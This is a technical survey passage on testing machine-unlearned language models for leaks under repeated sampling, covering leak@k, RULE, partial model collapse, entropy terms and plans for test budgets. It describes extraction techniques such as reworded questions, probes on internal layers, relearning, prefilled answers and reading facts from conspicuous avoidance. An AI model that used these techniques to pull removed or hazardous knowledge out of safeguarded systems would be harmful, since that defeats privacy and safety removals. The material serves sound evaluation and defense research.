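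Changing the question can also reveal knowledge that a direct question misses. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.2-3B could still answer questions about 25 facts from the 1986 Challenger disaster after unlearning. They asked about each fact in several wordings and counted it as known if any wording revealed it. After unlearning with RMU, direct questions revealed 4 percent of the facts. Adding indirect questions, which described the disaster without naming it, raised this to 80 percent. Reverse questions, which stated a fact and asked what event it belonged to, revealed 100 percent.

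The reverse questions give the weakest evidence, because they all concern the same disaster and a model could guess Challenger each time. The indirect questions ask for specific details, such as how many seconds into the flight the shuttle broke apart, so guessing is a less likely explanation for their result. A test that repeats only the direct question cannot measure how much a model reveals in response to these other wordings.

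### What a sample without leaks shows about the weights

A model can hold information that no sampling setting can reveal. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces, whatever the temperature or top-p. So if a pattern in the model's activations encodes the removed answer but only shifts all the logits equally, it has no effect on the output.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use this property to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model's output at a given step can reveal nothing about an answer that its activations still encode. The proof does not show that unlearning produces such models, so they looked for evidence by attaching a new output layer to each internal layer of several unlearned models. They trained these output layers on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest.

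One of their MUSE-News questions asks what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. The NPO model's ordinary output was 2004, but the new output layer attached near the end of the network gave the correct answer, 2005. Years are fairly easy to guess, so this result needs to be compared with a retrained model's answer, as a sampled leak would be. In the study, substantial information remained recoverable in this way across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, even when the usual output tests indicated successful unlearning.

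The same study also briefly retrained unlearned models on a small part of the forget set. After 75 training steps, scores on the removed MUSE-News content rose sharply for all the existing methods it tested. Relearning tests need a control too, since any model can learn from new examples. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for evaluating unlearning in models that handle both images and text, gives the same amount of extra training to a model trained only on the retain set. Recovery counts as evidence of surviving information only if the unlearned model recovers consistently faster than this control.

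A sample without leaks therefore puts an upper limit on how often a model reveals an answer to a particular wording at particular settings, but it does not show that the weights no longer contain the answer. On easily guessed questions, a complete absence of leaks is suspicious, because even a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess correctly. RULE, the remedy introduced with the leak@k measure, has a leak@128 of 0.041 on TOFU, while a model never trained on the authors scores 0.622. A model can avoid lucky guesses by refusing, producing gibberish or giving much less varied answers, none of which requires knowledge of the authors. If it still gives varied and plausible answers but almost never the correct one, its weights probably contain information about which answer to avoid.

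## Training and decoding changes meant to stop leaks under sampling

Researchers have designed a few remedies, including RULE, to prevent leaks under repeated sampling. Some retrain the model to make the removed answer too unlikely to appear in the samples. Others leave the weights alone and change the method for selecting tokens.

### Making answers predictable

If a model gives the same answer every time, drawing more answers reveals nothing new. Scholten and colleagues therefore train the model to vary less on forget-set questions. They measure variety by entropy, which for one token position is

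$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, has an entropy of 0.90. Sharpening it to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 reduces the entropy to 0.11. The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_f H_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r H_{\text{retain}}$$

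The two entropies are averages over the tokens of the answers in each set. The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes answers to forget-set questions more predictable. The weight λ_r is slightly negative, which keeps other answers varied. The first term can be any existing unlearning loss, and Scholten and colleagues use NPO.

They tested the method on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small open model. As λ_f increased, the standard deviation of the word-overlap scores on forget-set questions fell toward zero. Other abilities declined slightly. With the 10 percent forget set, TOFU's utility score was 0.503 without the entropy term and 0.492 at λ_f = 1. With the 5 percent set, it fell from 0.503 to 0.469. A negative λ_r made answers about real authors and world facts more varied than those of plain NPO.

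Low entropy alone does not prevent leaks, because a probability of 0.98 on the sensitive token satisfies the entropy term just as well as 0.98 on the safe one. The method therefore relies on the NPO loss to stop the true answer from being the most likely one. Where NPO fails to do this, the entropy term can make the model leak the answer in nearly every sample instead of occasionally.

Scholten and colleagues add a second safeguard, adaptive temperature scaling, during decoding. The software averages the top token's probability over the answer and switches to greedy decoding if the average exceeds 0.9. This removes small risks that remain after training, because greedy decoding never produces a removed answer while another answer is more likely.

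The average can exceed 0.9 even when one important token is uncertain. If 19 tokens of an answer have top probabilities of 0.99 and a name has only 0.50, the average is 0.97, so the software still switches to greedy decoding. This protection is part of the software, so it doesn't apply when someone runs the weights with a different program.

### A later test of the entropy term

Reisizadeh and colleagues later tested NPO with the entropy term on Llama-3.2-1B, and it leaked slightly more than plain NPO. Its leak@1 was 0.246 versus 0.206, and its leak@128 was 0.764 versus 0.745. Its greedy answers also leaked more often.

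The two experiments differ in more than the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^−6, a tenth of the original, and a different NPO constant. Their version of the loss has no term to preserve variety on the retain set. They also sampled without truncation and scored answers by entailment, while Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 and scored by word overlap.

The leak scores suggest that the entropy term had little effect in the later test. The difference between leak@2 and leak@1 is the chance that a first answer is safe and a second one leaks, which would be zero for a model that always repeated itself. The difference was 0.090 with the entropy term and 0.087 without it, so answers switched between safe and leaking about as often in both cases. The result is therefore weak evidence against a version of the method that makes answers predictable.

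### Partial model collapse

*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* proposes partial model collapse (PMC), which trains a model on its own answers. Model collapse is the loss of variety that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Developers normally try to avoid it, but PMC deliberately causes it on the forget-set questions.

For each question, the program draws several answers and picks the one that shares the fewest words with the original model's greedy answer. It trains the model on that answer, alongside ordinary training on the retain set, then draws new answers from the updated model. If a fraction s of the answers share no words with the original, the selected answer will be one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, where n is the number of answers drawn. Repeated sampling therefore helps find rare safe answers, for the same reason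 that it exposes rare leaks. With s = 0.05 and n = 10, the selected answer shares no words with the original 40 percent of the time. If the model learned to reproduce the selected answers exactly, s would rise to 0.40 and the figure would be 99.4 percent in the next round.

Collapse is slower in real training. With 10 answers per question, Phi-1.5 collapsed only during the eighth pass through the data, and with fewer answers per question it settled on responses that still overlapped with the original.

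PMC works without the true answer, which is useful when a developer is not allowed to keep the private data. But it selects answers for how much they differ from the original answer, without checking whether they are safe or make sense. The resulting answers included invented facts, gibberish and phrases such as "There is no public information". Llama-3.2-3B typically learned to give an empty answer. If the original greedy answer was wrong, moving the model away from it may not move the model away from the truth.

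The PMC experiments sampled 100 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B at T = 0.9 and p = 0.95. The PMC model's most revealing answers had almost no word overlap with the true ones. A model trained to reply "I don't know" also leaked little, but it leaked heavily when the testers forced its answers to begin with "The answer is:". The PMC model still leaked little under that test.

When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested PMC on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, its leak@1 was 0.010 and its leak@128 was 0.149, or about 60 of the 400 questions. The retain score was 0.235, more than a third below the original model's 0.369. The training settings may explain part of that loss. In the PMC experiments, utility dropped when the answers collapsed and then recovered quickly, so stopping training at the wrong time could make the method look worse. Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell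 only from 0.604 to 0.592.

### Training against sampled leaks

RULE (Robust Unlearning under Leak@k) uses leaks found by sampling as new training examples. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed it because an ordinary forget set contains only one wording of each answer, so a model can learn to avoid that wording and still give the same fact in other words. On TOFU, the procedure has four steps.

1. Unlearn the forget set once with an existing method, such as GradDiff.
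2. Draw 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. Score the answers by entailment. Add leaking answers to the forget set and correct answers about the other authors to the retain set.
4. Train for five passes through the enlarged sets, then return to step 2. Stop after three rounds.

The whole procedure takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. The table shows the results on TOFU at T = 1 and p = 1.

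| Method | leak@1 | leak@128 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy term | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

RULE leaked far less than the other methods and had the highest retain score. Its leak@128 of 0.041 corresponds to about 16 of the 400 questions, although Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the result as no leakage in their abstract. Doubling the number of answers per question from 64 to 128 added 0.012 to the leak score, more than any earlier doubling. If each later doubling adds at least as much, about 1,000 answers per question would reveal roughly twice as many facts.

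RULE also suppressed leaks that it probably never sampled. It draws 60 answers per question over three rounds, so a question that leaks in 1 percent of answers has a 55 percent chance of never leaking during training. By the earlier estimate, about a fifth of the questions leak less often than that under plain GradDiff. Training on the more common leaks must therefore have changed how the model answers questions about these authors in general. The model may have learned to avoid the facts in any wording, or its answers may have turned into gibberish, which is a real possibility because GradDiff relies on gradient ascent.

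### Reasons for caution about the RULE result

On TOFU, the same entailment score selects RULE's training examples and grades the final model, so training could remove the leaks the score detects and leave others in place. Suppose 26 percent of a model's answers leak and the score misses one leak in ten. If training removed only the detected leaks, about 2.6 percent of answers would still leak, but the measured rate would be zero. This is a worst case, since training against one wording usually affects similar ones. Grading the final model with a different method, such as the GPT-4o-mini judge, would show how much leakage the entailment score misses.

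The retain score has the same weakness. RULE scores higher than the original model, but it was also trained on extra answers that the entailment rule had marked correct.

The training and test questions are also the same. This is true of every unlearning method on TOFU, but RULE adapts more closely to the questions because it repeatedly samples and corrects the model's answers to each one. A test with reworded or indirect questions would show whether the protection extends beyond the original wording.

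MUSE-News offers a partial check because RULE's training questions there differ from the test questions. GPT-4o wrote a training question and a short answer for each passage, and Reisizadeh and colleagues checked by hand that none overlapped with the test questions. They started from a model treated with BLUR-NPO, drew 50 answers per question and counted a word-overlap score of at least 0.5 as a leak.

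The results on MUSE-News were much weaker than on TOFU. RULE's leak@1 was 0.15, slightly worse than the 0.12 of the BLUR-NPO model it started from. RULE did better than BLUR-NPO from two answers onward, and its leak@128 was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. The retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20, and the original model's was 0.32. Some of the gap between the benchmarks probably comes from the new questions, but MUSE-News also uses a different model and gives partial credit for matching words. Word overlap was used both to select the training examples and to grade the results, so this test does not address the first concern.

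### When avoiding the truth is a problem

RULE's leak@128 on TOFU is also far below that of the retrained reference model, which produces acceptable answers by chance to more than half of the questions within 128 attempts. Whether the lower score is a fault depends on why the developer removed the content.

A model that never states a private fact can still reveal it. Suppose the fact is the continent where a person was born, and the model names the other five continents but never the correct one. If it guessed evenly among all six, the chance that a particular continent would be missing from 100 answers would be about 1 in 80 million. An attacker who samples repeatedly can therefore identify the right answer by its absence.

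*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions. When an NPO model gave one option a very low probability, that option was often the correct answer, even though the test used reworded answers. PMC did not show this pattern.

If RULE gives gibberish or refuses, it leaves no such gap among plausible answers. But answering this way only about certain people could still reveal that somebody asked for their data to be removed. For privacy, matching the retrained model is a better target. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the MUSE benchmark's privacy score follows this principle. Zero is ideal, a negative score means too little unlearning, and a positive score means too much.

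Koh and colleagues also use entropy, but unlike Scholten and colleagues, they use it to decide how strongly to apply the forget loss to each token. They apply it most strongly where the model is uncertain, because those tokens usually carry the fact, while predictable words mostly provide grammar. On Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU's 10 percent forget set, their method gave the informative tokens an average probability of 0.415, the same as in the retrained model, compared with 0.568 for NPO. A matching average can still hide large differences on individual questions, and it does not measure how often complete answers leak.

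For hazardous knowledge, the aim is to keep users from getting correct instructions, so a score below the reference model's is not a fault in itself. A correct instruction can do harm even if the model guessed it. To learn from what the model avoids, an attacker would have to compare a short list of candidates that included the right one, and having such a list is less likely for a long procedure than for a birthplace. Someone who can retrain the model may still be able to recover the knowledge.

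### Changing the sampler instead of the weights

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its probabilities each time it picks a token. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, do this by first raising the temperature, the opposite of the usual advice. A small classifier then estimates, for each possible next token, how likely it is that the text belongs to the retain set. The new probability is

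$$p'(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T} f(y)$$

where p is the model's probability for token y, f is the classifier's estimate and T is at least 1. As an illustration, suppose the model gives a removed token a probability of 0.99 and a safe one 0.01, while the classifier gives them 0.02 and 0.98. At T = 1, the removed token still has a probability of 0.67, because the model's confidence outweighs the correction. At T = 2, its probability falls to 0.17. Block and colleagues prove that without the higher temperature, even a small classifier error can cause a large leak when the forgotten content is very concentrated.

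On TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, the method matched the retrained model more closely than the ten others tested, while training only 0.03 percent as many parameters as the full model has. But the test compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, so it does not show how often a leak appears in repeated samples. In the illustration, a probability of 0.17 per draw would make a leak almost certain within 128 draws. The protection also disappears if someone runs the base model without the classifier, because the method leaves that model unchanged.

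The simplest remedy is to fix a low temperature or top-p on the server. In the TOFU grid, a top-p of 0.2 kept leakage nearly flat up to 128 answers. But a low setting cannot stop a model from giving a removed answer that already ranks first, as happens with NPO on 76 of the 400 questions.

A fixed limit also affects every user and every topic. Scholten and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced the spread of answers on unrelated tasks as well as on forget-set questions. This most disadvantages people who draw many answers and choose the best, such as programmers who can test each one. Chen and colleagues showed in code-writing tests that such users do better at a higher temperature. Adaptive temperature scaling is more selective because it switches to greedy decoding only when the model's confidence is high.

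Users can partly get around a fixed limit by rewording the question, since each wording can have a different greedy answer. If the server also returns token probabilities from before truncation, users can see a suppressed token without sampling it. Once the weights are public, the server's limits no longer apply.

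## Whether one sample can rank models, and how to plan a test with many

A developer choosing between these remedies may only need to know which model leaks least, not the exact leak rates. One greedy answer per question takes little compute and is largely repeatable, and it would be enough if it ranked the models correctly. Across almost all their benchmarks and methods, Reisizadeh and colleagues find that the ranking stays the same as temperature, top-p and k change, and that it matches the ranking under greedy decoding.

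### How often the order changes

The TOFU results at T = 1 and p = 1 cover nine models, including the original and retrained ones, which makes 36 pairs. Only one pair changes order between k = 1 and k = 128, where k is the number of answers per question. LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO at k = 1 (0.049 against 0.109) and still slightly less at k = 64, but more at k = 128 (0.602 against 0.552).

The other comparisons in their tables show equally few reversals. On TOFU, one pair out of 28 changes order when the tester replaces greedy answers with the average of random ones. BLUR-NPO goes from leaking slightly more than the retrained model to leaking less. On MUSE-News, RULE and BLUR-NPO swap ranks between k = 1 and k = 128, and the other 14 pairs keep their order. All three reversals involve BLUR-NPO, one of the stronger methods. These reversals matter despite being few, because a developer is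 most likely to choose among the stronger methods.

Models can also keep the same order as k grows without the order being informative. On MUSE-News, SimNPO, NPO and GradDiff score 0.29, 0.23 and 0.22 at k = 1, and 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 at k = 128. Gaps of one point on 100 questions are too small to rank the models. At k = 8, SimNPO scores above the original model (0.74 against 0.69), which probably reflects noise.

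Hayes and colleagues found a clearer reversal between Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, two models of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Pythia reproduced more of the 10,000 Enron excerpts under greedy decoding. Under sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of attempts, so the reversal came from the change in decoding method, not from repetition. Pythia's greedy rate was only 0.76 percent, or 76 excerpts, so near ties between the top two tokens could easily decide which model ranked higher under greedy decoding.

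In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy score, but their ranking under repeated sampling depended on the number of answers. Llama at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 answers per request it failed on more.

### Why two models can trade places

Suppose model A always leaks the answers to 10 percent of the questions and never leaks the rest, while model B has a 5 percent chance of leaking the answer to any question each time it responds. With one random response per question, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.05. With 128 responses per question, counting a question as leaked if any response reveals the answer, A still scores 0.10, but B scores 0.999.

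LoUK and BLUR-NPO differ in the same direction, though much less. The chance that two answers to the same question both leak is 2 × leak@1 − leak@2. Dividing this by leak@1 gives the chance that a second answer leaks when the first one did, which is about 35 percent for LoUK and 45 percent for BLUR-NPO. LoUK's leaks are therefore less concentrated in questions that leak often, so more attempts keep producing leaks on new questions.

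Neither ranking is wrong: k = 1 describes users who each ask once, and k = 128 describes one who keeps asking.

One random answer per question can rank models well by their average. On TOFU, NPO and NPO with the entropy term have true averages of about 0.206 and 0.246. For a fixed set of questions, the variance of a one-answer test is (leak@2 − leak@1) divided by the number of questions. With 400 questions, the difference between the two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.021, so the test would rank them in the wrong order only about 3 percent of the time. This error rate does not apply to greedy answers, because they do not estimate the average.

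### Which settings to test

A test should cover the default settings and the most revealing settings users can select. For a model with public weights, users can select any settings, so the test should include T = 1 with no truncation. Somewhat higher temperatures are also worth trying when the removed content is a short fact.

Default settings differ even within one company's models. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* gives default temperatures of 0.0 for its moonshot-v1 models, 0.6 for the Kimi K2 series and 1.0 for the K2 thinking models, all with a top-p of 1.0. Greedy decoding is therefore the right test of what a moonshot-v1 user sees by default. The K2 thinking models default to the settings that leaked most on TOFU.

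Many newer models do not let users choose the sampling settings. Kimi K2.6 has a fixed temperature and a fixed top-p of 0.95. Google has deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore these settings. Google says future generations will return an error if a request includes them. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p. Anthropic says the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either setting but not both, so a tester cannot run a full grid of temperature and top-p combinations on it.

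According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for settings such as temperature and top-p varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

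When sampling settings are fixed, a tester does not need to try a grid of them, because the default is also the most revealing choice available. But the tester cannot run the usual greedy test. If the only temperature is 1, a single answer is a random draw, and a second tester may get a different one.

Some services may silently ignore sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and that the service will ignore them. A tester could run a complete grid on such a service, find the same leakage everywhere and wrongly conclude that decoding does not matter. A simple check is to ask for a random word 20 times at T = 0 and 20 times at T = 1. If the answers vary as much at T = 0 as at T = 1, the service is probably ignoring the temperature.

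Other settings now need the attention that temperature used to get. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and users control only how much. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the default effort as medium, down from high in the previous model, so a test that leaves effort unset would compare the two models under different conditions. Safety classifiers can also decline a request to Opus 5.5, and a developer can have declined requests sent to a different model. Unless the tester records these events, the score may reflect the classifier or the replacement model instead of Opus 5.5.

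Outside testers can no longer run some tests. Google's newer models and Claude Fable 5.1 reject requests in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer, which Anthropic confirms for Claude Fable 5.1. Testers therefore cannot begin these models' answers with "The answer is:", the opening that exposed the model trained to reply "I don't know".

### How many generations

The number of generations should depend on how many attempts, m, an attacker is likely to make and what chance of success, r, the developer can tolerate over those attempts. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values, because a leaked phone number is worse than a leaked stock phrase. They suggest basing m on the attacker's resources.

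The tolerated leak probability per answer, q, satisfies (1 − q)^m = 1 − r. A sample of n answers without a leak rules out a probability that high, at 95 percent confidence, if (1 − q)^n is at most 0.05. Combining the two conditions gives

$$n \ge m\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

The table shows the number of leak-free answers needed for each question.

| Tolerated chance of a leak | Answers needed per expected attempt | For 10 attempts | For 128 attempts |
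|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 44 | 554 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 285 | 3,640 |
| 5% | 58.4 | 585 | 7,476 |
| 1% | 298.1 | 2,981 | 38,154 |

By this standard, a tester who sees no leak in 200 answers can put the risk of a leak below 5 percent only for three attempts or fewer. A test that allows one leak needs about 1.6 times as many answers. When the required number of answers becomes impractical, a tester with access to the weights can use teacher-forced scoring or importance sampling instead.

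A tester can also save effort by sampling 20 answers to every question, then sampling more for the questions that have not leaked. This works well for finding which questions can leak, but it does not suit the standard leak@k estimator, which assumes that the tester chose the number of answers before seeing any results.

### Sample sizes for a majority verdict

Larsen recommends far fewer answers: one under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling answers from several temperatures. These numbers come from a test in which Llama 3.1 8B answered each request 20 times. Larsen treated the most common label among the answers as the true verdict, then measured how often the majority label in smaller samples of the same answers matched it.

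| Answers used | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

The agreement is somewhat inflated because, at a fixed temperature, the true verdict is based on only five answers and the three-answer sample comes from those same five.

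Majority voting creates a larger problem for leak testing because it discards rare answers by design. Suppose a model complies with a request 20 percent of the time and refuses otherwise. A majority vote over three answers shows compliance 10 percent of the time, and a vote over ten answers does so less than 1 percent of the time. The vote describes the model's usual behavior more reliably as answers are added, but the chance that at least one answer complies rises from 20 percent with one answer to 49 percent with three and 89 percent with ten. A tester looking for leaks should use the same answers but count any leak among them.

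Larsen also estimated how many attempts a persistent user would need to get a fully compliant answer. Among the 454 combinations of request and model that produced at least one such answer in 20 tries, the median expected number of attempts was 2, and 69 percent complied within five. These figures describe the easy cases, because the selection left out nearly all requests that models rarely comply with.

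### More prompts or more generations

A fixed number of answers can be spread over many prompts or concentrated on a few. More prompts are better for estimating the average leak rate on a certain kind of question. Based on NPO's leak@1 and leak@2 on TOFU, 400 answers would give a standard error of about 0.020 if each went to a different question, and about 0.064 if they were 20 answers to each of 20 questions. Even 200 answers to each of 400 questions, or 80,000 in total, would only reduce the error from about 0.020 to about 0.014, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

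Measuring how often a model leaks in response to one wording takes repeated generations, but that rate may not predict the rate for other wordings. In Angell and colleagues' test of paraphrased requests, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10^−7 for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 0.19 for whichever of its 25 rewordings had the highest probability. At those rates, 10,000 answers to the original request would have less than a 1 percent chance of including a harmful one, while 10 answers to the reworded request would have an 88 percent chance.

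Ordinary sampling could not confirm an estimate as small as the first one, but the example still shows that a large test can fail because it uses only one prompt.

A tester who wants to find out whether a fact can leak at all does at least as well, on average, by using a new wording for every answer as by repeating one wording. Let q be the probability that an answer to a given wording leaks the fact, and let q̄ be the average of q over all the wordings the tester might use. If the tester draws N wordings at random and gets one answer to each, the probability that none of the answers leaks the fact is (1 − q̄)^N. If the tester picks one wording at random and repeats it N times, that probability is the average of (1 − q)^N, which cannot be smaller. Suppose one wording in 25 leaks 19 percent of the time and the others never leak. With 100 answers, a tester who uses a new random wording each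 time has a 53 percent chance of finding the leak, while one who repeats a single random wording has only a 4 percent chance.

A practical plan is to sample a few answers to each of many wordings, then many more answers to the wordings that look riskiest. Only the new answers should count toward the estimated leak rate, because a wording that looked worst in a small sample probably looked worse than it is.

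Angell and colleagues also used a random 30 percent of all 7,725 rewordings to estimate how risk varies, then predicted the risk from the rest. If F(τ) is the share of wordings with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were close to the observed values. However, a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the result does not show that the method works for new topics.

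### Cost and random variation

Repeated sampling is cheap for small models. Reisizadeh and colleagues report these times for 200 answers per question, using NVIDIA A40 graphics processors.

| Benchmark | Answers | Time to generate | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 80,000 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| MUSE-News | 20,000 | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| WMDP | 40,000 | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

On TOFU, scoring takes three times as long as generating, so a faster scoring rule would save more time than a faster sampler. The nine random settings in the grid would take about six hours per model. At the same speed, 7,476 answers to each of the 400 questions would take about 25 hours. These times are rough, since the paper also lists 20 minutes for a stage of RULE that generates only about 26,000 answers on TOFU.

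Commercial models cost more. If each answer used 300 output tokens, 80,000 answers would cost about $180 on Gemini 3.6 Flash and $480 on Claude Opus 5.5 at list prices for output tokens. A test with 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests would cost about $7,000 on Gemini and $19,000 on Claude. Hidden reasoning can multiply the number of tokens and so raise the cost. Anthropic halves the price for batched requests.

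At this cost, sampling adds very little random noise. GradDiff's standard deviation between seeds on TOFU was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128. If other models vary about as much, the difference between two models at k = 128 has a standard deviation of about 0.009. The 0.050 gap between LoUK and BLUR-NPO is more than five times that, so the reversal is almost certainly real for these 400 questions and these two trained models.

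New questions could give a different result. If the 400 questions were an independent sample from a larger set, the standard error of one model's score at k = 128 could be as high as about 0.025, several times the variation between seeds. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this error. But the TOFU questions come in groups of 20 about the same author, so they give less information than 400 unrelated questions would. Resampling whole author groups when calculating the uncertainty can account for this. Retraining with the same method and a different seed would show how much the result depends on one training run.

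### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to repeat a sampling test or compare it with another:

- The exact model version, the date and the route of access. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically, so a model's name alone may not identify what the tester measured.
- Temperature, top-p and every other truncation setting, with the order in which the software applies them. If the provider fixes or ignores a setting, the report should say so.
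- The reasoning effort, the system prompt, the maximum answer length, and any classifier or replacement model that was active.
- The number of prompts, how the tester chose them, and the number of wordings for each fact.
- The number of generations per prompt, and whether the tester fixed it in advance.
- The scoring rule and its threshold. For a judge model, this includes its version, its temperature and the results of any human check.
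- The greedy score where available, the average score of a random answer, and leak@k for several values of k.
- The same scores for the original model and a retrained reference model, so that readers can correct for guesses.
- The number of leaks for each question, from which readers can calculate leak@k for any k up to the number of generations.
- An upper bound on the leak probability for questions with no observed leak.
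- Separate estimates of the uncertainty from sampling, from the choice of questions and from training.
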